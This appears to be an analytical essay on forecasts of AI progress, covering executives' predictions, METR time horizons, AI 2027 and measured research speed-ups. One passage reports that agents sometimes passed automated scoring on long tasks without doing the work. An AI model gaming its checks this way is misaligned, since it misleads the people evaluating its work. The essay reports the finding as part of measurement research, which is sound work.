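Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* argued that Altman's forecast had not come true.

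Altman's sentence is hard to grade because the words "may" and "first" make it true if even a single company had a useful agent, and some software companies had one in 2025. The prediction market *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change* used a much stricter test. It would resolve "yes" only if the main news networks reported mass layoffs due to AI, or if American productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) grew by more than 5% in the year for reasons other than a recession or recovery. Growth of about 1% is normal. Traders gave this a 10% chance, but they could have thought it unlikely and still expected agents to be useful.

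*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of its hiring. Reading the agents' output had become a bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Change has been slower elsewhere. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its models reported few layoffs but reduced hiring.

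Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period ends in 2030. But in July 2026 his company's economist, Peter McCrory, wrote that workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI had not fared worse than others. According to Fortune (2026), he also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. He pointed out that no occupation on the US Labor Department's list consists entirely of tasks that people give to Claude.

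### Schmidt, Hassabis and LeCun

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one forecast about jobs and one about AI's abilities in 2025. In April he said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which did not happen. In July he predicted world-class AI mathematicians within about a year, a forecast Gary Marcus dismissed as fantasy. The Navier–Stokes solution came 14 months later. Schmidt was right about what AI would be able to do in both fields, but he overestimated how quickly employers would act on it.

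Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious than his rivals. In 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and he thinks it may need one or two more breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take years, perhaps a decade. AI Forecast Ledger lists both forecasts as pending.

Cautious forecasts can also be wrong. LeCun said in January 2022 that no language model trained only on text, not even a future "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly by early 2023.

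### A few months late, or one in five

In October 2026 Todd compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had expected too little. Company leaders were the main exception, but they were only slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger sounds far harsher. In its issue of September 4, 2026, it had settled five forecasts and counted one as met, the gold medal at the Olympiad. It credits that forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who doesn't run an AI company. Yudkowsky had only put the chance of gold by 2025 at more than 16%, in a bet with Paul Christiano, who put it below 8%. The four failures were the forecasts by Hinton, Musk (on AI smarter than any human), Amodei and Altman.

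Much of the conflict comes from how each treats a forecast that comes true late. Redwood Research's estimate of nine to 15 months for Amodei's forecast is well within Todd's range, but the Ledger counts the forecast simply as a failure, as it does Hinton's. The wording of the test also matters. The Ledger records Hinton's claim as deep learning outperforming radiologists, but grades it on whether AI had displaced them by about 2021. The table gives a strict and a lenient test for each of the four failures.

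| Forecast | Strict test | Result | Lenient test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Fewer radiologists by 2021 | Failed | AI better at one kind of scan by 2021 | Passed |
| Amodei | 90% of all new code by September 2025 | Failed | 90% on some Anthropic teams by October 2025 | Passed |
| Altman | Mass layoffs or a productivity boom in 2025 | Failed | Agents change one company's output in 2025 | Probably passed |
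| Musk | AI beats everyone at everything by the end of 2025 | Failed | AI beats everyone at all mental work by then | Failed |

The grading standard can change a forecasting score a lot, even when the same people grade the same predictions. The annual State of AI Report, from the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full.

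No grading rule can correct for an unusual choice of forecasts, though. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which people tend to repeat because they are extreme, and extreme predictions are more likely to fail. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its success rate is zero by design. It also includes the *Life* magazine quotation that Minsky denied. Todd's rule has the opposite weakness, because it comes from 18 months in which AI advanced unusually fast. Musk's robotaxis took almost four times as long as he had promised, and Hinton's prediction has still not come true.

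Five forecasts are also too few to establish a success rate. If half of all such predictions came true, a random sample of five would contain at most one success about 19% of the time. Todd's rule is the better guide to what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, but it shouldn't be applied to jobs.

### Targets that companies work toward

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he added. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target.

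OpenAI had unusual control over this result, since it could put more people and computers on the project if it fell behind, and it decided what counted as an intern. Success is good evidence that OpenAI's managers knew roughly what their models would be able to do in 11 months. It is weaker evidence about how predictable AI is in general, because companies usually choose targets they expect to reach.

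Altman announced the March 2028 date for an automated researcher 29 months in advance. If leaders' delays grow in proportion to the length of their forecasts, the worst case of Todd's rule implies that it could arrive as late as January 2033. If their delays never exceed about a year, it will arrive by around March 2029. Todd's rule is about six-month forecasts, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

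The semiconductor industry did this on a much larger scale. In the early 1990s American chipmakers began to publish a shared roadmap, which companies from Europe and Asia later joined. It set out how small the parts of a chip should be each year, up to 15 years ahead, and what equipment and materials that would require. A chipmaker can't move to a new generation until its suppliers are ready, and a supplier that is ready too early has no customers, so both gained from working to the same dates. Companies that feared falling behind then tried to beat the schedule. The 1994 edition assumed a new generation every three years, but by the end of the decade the interval was closer to two, and later editions brought the dates forward.

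The 2001 edition of the chip industry's shared roadmap projected that parts of a processor would run at more than 20 gigahertz by 2016, but chips began to overheat, and ordinary processors stayed at around four. The roadmap did mark in red each requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. OpenAI gave no such list with its two dates. Those dates are also one company's goals rather than an industry's agreement, although rivals that take them seriously may speed up to match them.

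### Inside knowledge and the incentive to exaggerate

Leaders know about their companies' unreleased models, how much computing power is on order and which experiments have worked. This knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next few months, but even then it has limits. The Navier–Stokes solution, for example, surprised Noam Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI.

Company leaders also gain from predicting that AI will advance quickly, because such forecasts attract investors, recruits and press coverage. Intelligibberish calls these forecasts marketing. Redwood Research makes a more specific complaint about Anthropic, which has an incentive to exaggerate progress but also wants governments and the public to trust its warnings about dangerous AI. The post expressed concern that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if "powerful AI" did not arrive by early 2027, the company's predicted date,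 which is now only months away.

A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast less informative, though not necessarily false. Suppose a chief executive predicts a breakthrough "within a year" 90% of the time when one is coming and 60% of the time when one isn't. Someone who thought the chance of a breakthrough was 30% should raise that estimate to only about 39% after hearing the prediction. If the executive made the prediction only 10% of the time when no breakthrough was coming, the estimate should rise to about 79%.

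A forecast that goes against the speaker's interest should count for more than one that serves it. Hassabis's later dates for AGI are a fair example, since they do little to help Google raise money or hire. LeCun's caution is a less clear example because he had long promoted a different approach to AI and has since founded a company to build it.

Todd's finding suggests that the incentive only slightly distorts near-term forecasts of capability. The leaders predicted advances too early, as one would expect given their interests, but superforecasters and academics with much less at stake made larger errors by predicting them too late.

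In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that within 12 months AI would work with people to make a Nobel prize-winning discovery. According to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*, he also expects companies run entirely by AI to earn millions of dollars within 18 months, two-legged robots to help tradespeople within two years, and AI systems to be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028. The Nobel forecast may be the hardest to check, because the committees often wait decades to honor a discovery.

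### Anthropic's staff and the public

Clark's colleagues largely share his optimism. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI will improve.

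Differences in survey method may explain some of the gap. The public could answer "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers, while employees could only skip a question. The public figure also isn't very stable, since it rose to 44% when a polling company repeated the survey a month later. But neither point comes close to explaining the 52-percentage-point gap.

Answers about people's own jobs are harder to compare. Employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030 on average, and American workers expected 28%. Both could be right, because programming is easier to automate than nursing or plumbing. The groups also differ in their experience of AI, with 59% of employees who use it saying it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use it at work.

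When Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Growth of 2% to 3% is normal. The respondents did not forecast these figures themselves, and probably few would have endorsed them. The largest source of the difference was beliefs about how much time AI saves. Employees who judge this from their own work may expect the rest of the economy to adopt AI as readily as Anthropic has, which is the mistake Schmidt made about programmers.

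The survey can't show whether working at an AI company makes people better forecasters. Employees know more about AI, but people who expect it to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and many Anthropic employees own shares in the company. On the LEAP panel, staff of AI companies gave much the same forecasts as economists and academic computer scientists, so the gap that Sacher and colleagues found may be mainly between people who follow AI closely and people who don't.

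## Forecasts calculated from measured trends

A forecaster can calculate a date for a milestone by picking a quantity that has grown steadily, fitting a growth rate to it, choosing the level that counts as the milestone, and solving for when the trend reaches that level. Simply extending a trend outscored the typical XPT participant, which is some evidence for the method. But no measurement can determine which level to choose, and that choice can move the date by years.

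### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used trends in computing power to estimate when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one with as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, based her estimates on biology.

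One low estimate, about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, was roughly the number a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was the number performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network with about as much processing power as a brain.

Three trends then determined how soon developers could afford that much computation. She expected its price to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Taking 2.5 years for the algorithms, the three trends add up to

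1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year

so a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, takes about 2.6 years. Between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ there are 17 tenfold increases, which would take about 43 years, and longer once spending could no longer keep doubling. Her median date of 2052 therefore depended heavily on how she weighted the biological estimates.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought a less capable AI would be enough, one that could automate AI research. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type now mostly give central dates in the 2030s, and complain that no independent group has validated the influential ones.

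### METR's time horizon

Computing power is an input to AI, while the time horizon measures what AI can do, which is closer to what most people want to forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

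If d is the length of a task and H is the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

odds of success = (H/d)ᵇ

where b sets how quickly success falls off. For the best public models of early 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 1.5 hours is an eighth of 12, so 8ᵇ = 4 and b is 2/3. On the same curve the 99% horizon would be about 44 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort it. Still, anyone who needs AI to be reliable should find 12 hours much less impressive than it sounds.

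The horizon also differs from the time the AI spends working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a doubling time to a date

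If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Setting this equal to the required length, H*, and solving for t gives

t = T × log₂(H*/H₀)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. To reach tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, AI would need another 3.8 doublings. That would take 27 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 15 months if it doubles every four. The table also gives results for tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) and for an 80% success rate, where the starting horizon is 1.5 hours.

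| Milestone | Doublings needed | Date if T is 7 months | Date if T is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| One month, 80% success | 6.8 | January 2030 | May 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 |
| One year, 80% success | 10.4 | February 2032 | July 2029 |

The forecast date for 50% success on the month-long task is 11 months later at the slower rate than at the faster one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 12 months even at the faster rate, and by 21 months at the slower one. "AI can do a month's work" could reasonably mean either success rate.

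Errors in the starting figure matter somewhat less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and considered a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual spread between people. Such an error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months of growth.

### How the doubling time has changed

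METR published its original estimate of a seven-month doubling time in March 2025. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
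|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't run the oldest models on the new tasks, so the first row combines new results with old ones.)

The trend is faster for recent models on either set of tasks, so the change of tasks doesn't fully explain the speed-up. But it did make the speed-up look larger, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. By contrast, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. The doubling time seems to depend more on which tasks METR includes than on exactly how long people take to do them.

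Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the speed-up in four measures of AI ability. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Progress had sped up on three measures: the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines fit these three best, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the other. Several steadily steepening curves fit almost as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once, around 2024, or is still speeding up.

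The fourth measure, a set of coding problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three lean towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

A forecast based on the long-run rate would have been too low. Cotra explained on Planned Obsolescence that this rate implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that she chose 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by early March, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. METR has since labeled measurements above 16 hours on its tasks unreliable, so they can't show when AI passed 24 hours.

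### What the tasks leave out

The uncertainty is so large because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Metavert reports that METR also reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the runs illegitimate, because agents sometimes find a way to pass the automated scoring without doing the work.

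The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used the same 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length goes from two to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the fast growth in 2024, when models were moving through the easier range, but not the growth that followed. Horizons rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every three months even though difficulty climbs steadily over that range.

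Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so "exponential improvement" may reflect the choice of scale more than the AI. He is right that a curve's shape can't show how fast AI is improving in general. The objection doesn't apply to a forecast of the horizon itself, but someone still has to show that a month-long horizon means AI can do a month of real work.

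There are good reasons to doubt that METR's results carry over to ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. The people it times are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

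In November 2026 METR published a broader set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so forecasts of when that research will be automated could be wrong if they rely on coding results alone.

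### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast to use time horizons. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Its underlying model allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then even infinitely many doublings take only

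T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each is only 5% shorter, that takes 80 months. A few years of noisy data aren't enough to distinguish 5% from 10%, so the forecaster has to use judgment to choose between dates more than three years apart.

The scenario did make many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work by giving each measure a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which gives a multiplier of about a third.

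Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that events overall were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The top score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of its prediction. The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but they consider that a worse indicator. In July they added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%.

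At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and hiring to slow, so they moved the range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction, because a graph they shared with the scenario contained an error. The 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central path from the actual model. In August 2025, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, had already pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The best public models had reached only about 1.5 hours in early 2026, so the published graph was wrong. It is still the fairer basis for a grade, since it was what readers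 saw.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the inputs that April. It forecast when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder", which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

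On a simple exponential starting at 1.5 hours, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, and his lower requirement brings it forward by another six. He based the first change mostly on data, but the second on an impression of one model. The two changes aren't independent reasons for an earlier date, because Opus 4.6 contributed to both.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

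All these trends would become poor guides if AI began to speed up the research that produces better AI. To find out whether this was happening, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

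Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

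Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no other change of pace, and that only the unreleased models make this hard to believe. METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, so there is reason to trust its account, but other forecasters have to accept the 80% largely without being able to check it.

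Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is larger than it sounds. She now works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model with equal weights,

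rate of discovery = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, labor must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which roughly agrees with her figure. This is weak confirmation because people may misjudge their own speed-up and her model is very simple.

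### The November 2026 update

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about the result of attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI. That put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February they had graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule. They had published new forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

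They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new dates come from several calculations.

| Calculation | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
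| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the old model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These forecasts are less independent than they look, because most rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's reports about its own work, or both. If the true speed-up is 1.3-fold, several of them will be too early. The last calculation is the least reliable because it discards more than 96% of the old model's runs and relies on the rest, even though the model had just failed to predict the present. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, they got a later date.

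Eleven days after the update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, time horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Time horizons on the original *AI 2027* path were more than 110 times longer than either company's figure.

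A gap that large is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate in the earlier table. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a bigger problem for the extrapolations than a constant gap, because it suggests that real work has a longer doubling time, so the delay would keep growing. But four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend.

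## Estimates of the gap between advances

Forecasters can use a trend to predict dates only for abilities with years of measurements. Some have instead estimated the time between advances, based either on researchers' memories of past progress or on the number of discoveries still needed.

### Memories of past progress

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether it had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it. Some said there was no difference.

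| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

In all three surveys, a majority of respondents said progress was faster in the second half of their time in their area. But the median respondent in 2023 had spent only five years there, so the typical comparison was between roughly 2018 to early 2021 and the two and a half years after that. Recent advances are also easier to remember, and newcomers may not notice all the progress being made. Researchers could therefore say throughout their careers that the second half was faster, even if the pace never changed. The percentages don't measure how much faster progress became, so their drop after 2016 isn't evidence of a slowdown.

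### Extrapolating from the distance covered

A more ambitious method, which also produced the 19-year estimate in the 2023 ESPAI, extrapolates from how far a field has already come. If it has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level in T years and keeps the same speed, then

years left = T × (1 − f) / f

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, guessed that his old area of the field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. At that rate, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. A few veterans of the field at a conference roughly agreed with him.

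Hanson kept asking experts he met until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers, including 5% for reasoning by analogy, less than 1% for robotic grasping and 20% for language processing. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates that the median answer implies that human-level AI will arrive 372 years after 2020.

Language is the best test of the method so far. Claire Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implies human-level ability in about 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implies 2196. Language models were writing good school essays by 2023, so both dates now look far too late. Cardie and Kautz may still have judged the distance well, because the dates also depend on progress continuing at a constant speed. Kautz had noticed progress speeding up over the five years before his estimate.

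A constant rate of progress is a strange assumption over centuries. Computing power became vastly cheaper during the 20 years that Hanson's experts were judging. Extending their rate for 380 years assumes 19 more periods like that one, which would provide so much computing power that researchers would probably reach human-level AI long before the end.

The ESPAI surveys produced much earlier dates. AI Impacts calculated a median of 2056 from 107 usable answers in 2016. The 2023 survey's figure of 19 years gives 2042, 14 years earlier, and the median date for HLMI moved earlier by the same amount between those surveys.

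Hanson suggested that his own survey implied later dates because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. To test this, AI Impacts grouped the 2016 respondents by how long they had worked in their area.

| Time in the area | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

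The more experienced respondents' answers imply later dates, which probably explains part of the gap between the two surveys. The calculation divides the progress still needed by the average rate of progress during a respondent's time in the field. Counting from 2016, the newcomers' answers imply 28 years and the longest-serving group's imply 146. If both groups thought the same amount of progress remained, the newcomers recalled an average rate about five times as high.

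Progress had sped up, but that alone probably can't explain a fivefold difference. Suppose the newcomers had been in the field for five years and the veterans for 25. Even if all the progress in those 25 years had come in the last five, the average rate of progress over the newcomers' careers would be only five times the average over the veterans'. Some researchers might describe the years before deep learning that way, but that would ignore a lot of progress, including Deep Blue.

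The newcomers may have exaggerated what they had seen, or the veterans may have thought human level was further away. The choice of area also matters. Hanson asked about fields as people had defined them 20 years earlier, because new fields tend to form around recent successes, while the ESPAI respondents named their own areas, and many just said "machine learning" or "deep learning". The longest-serving group had only eight people, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

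The newcomers' date of 2044 looks more plausible today than the veterans' 2162, but this doesn't mean the newcomers remembered the past more accurately. Giving too much weight to the last few years can improve a forecast when a field is speeding up.

### Counting the missing breakthroughs

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said AGI was one or two breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast. One missing piece is a way for AI to keep learning after training, which he said "has not been cracked yet" in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). In another interview, he said the number of breakthroughs needed could be "a small handful, less than five", and gave a 50% chance that the transformer alone would be enough, according to Stellar Moments.

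Others are less specific. Yann LeCun lists four abilities he thinks language models lack: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, and planning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

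These views are hard to combine because the number of discoveries needed may be larger or smaller than the number of missing abilities. The AAAI respondents who doubted scaling presumably thought AI needed at least one new idea, but they may have thought it needed many.

A count becomes a forecast only when someone adds a rate. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average of r a year. The chance that at least n arrive within t years is

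1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

Deep learning's success in the ImageNet contest came in October 2012, the transformer in June 2017 and the first reasoning model in September 2024. These advances were about six years apart on average. The table compares that rate with one breakthrough a year.

| Breakthroughs needed | Median wait at one every six years | Chance within three years | Median wait at one a year | Chance within three years |
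|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 39% | 0.7 years | 95% |
| 2 | 10.1 years | 9% | 1.7 years | 80% |
| 4 | 22 years | 0.2% | 3.7 years | 35% |

Hassabis now expects AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in two to three years. In June 2026 he had said three to five years, and he shortened the estimate in October, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). If AI needs two more breakthroughs, he must expect them to come much faster than one every six years. That is reasonable, since far more people work on AI now and AI does some of the research.

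The estimated historical rate is also sensitive to which breakthroughs are counted. Adding AlphaGo and GPT-3 to the list cuts the average gap to three years. People recognize most breakthroughs only in hindsight, so a forecaster who counts the missing ones has to guess at things nobody has discovered yet.

### A median after the year 3000

Insight-based models allow for uncertainty about how many insights are still needed. Epoch AI reviewed one that used a list of insights since 1945 that were at least as important as the LSTM, a 1997 design that lets a neural network retain information over long sequences. The modelers fitted a straight line to the number of insights over time and assumed the trend would continue. They then needed a probability distribution for the share of necessary insights that researchers had already found.

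One option in the model was a Pareto distribution, which gives substantial probability to very large numbers. In a simple version, the chance that AI needs more than m times as many insights as researchers have found so far is (1/m)ᵃ. A smaller a makes very large totals more likely. If insights arrive steadily, finding m times as many takes m times as long. Counting from 1945 and starting the forecast in 2020, after 75 years, the chance of AI within t years of 1945 is

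F(t) = 1 − (75/t)ᵃ

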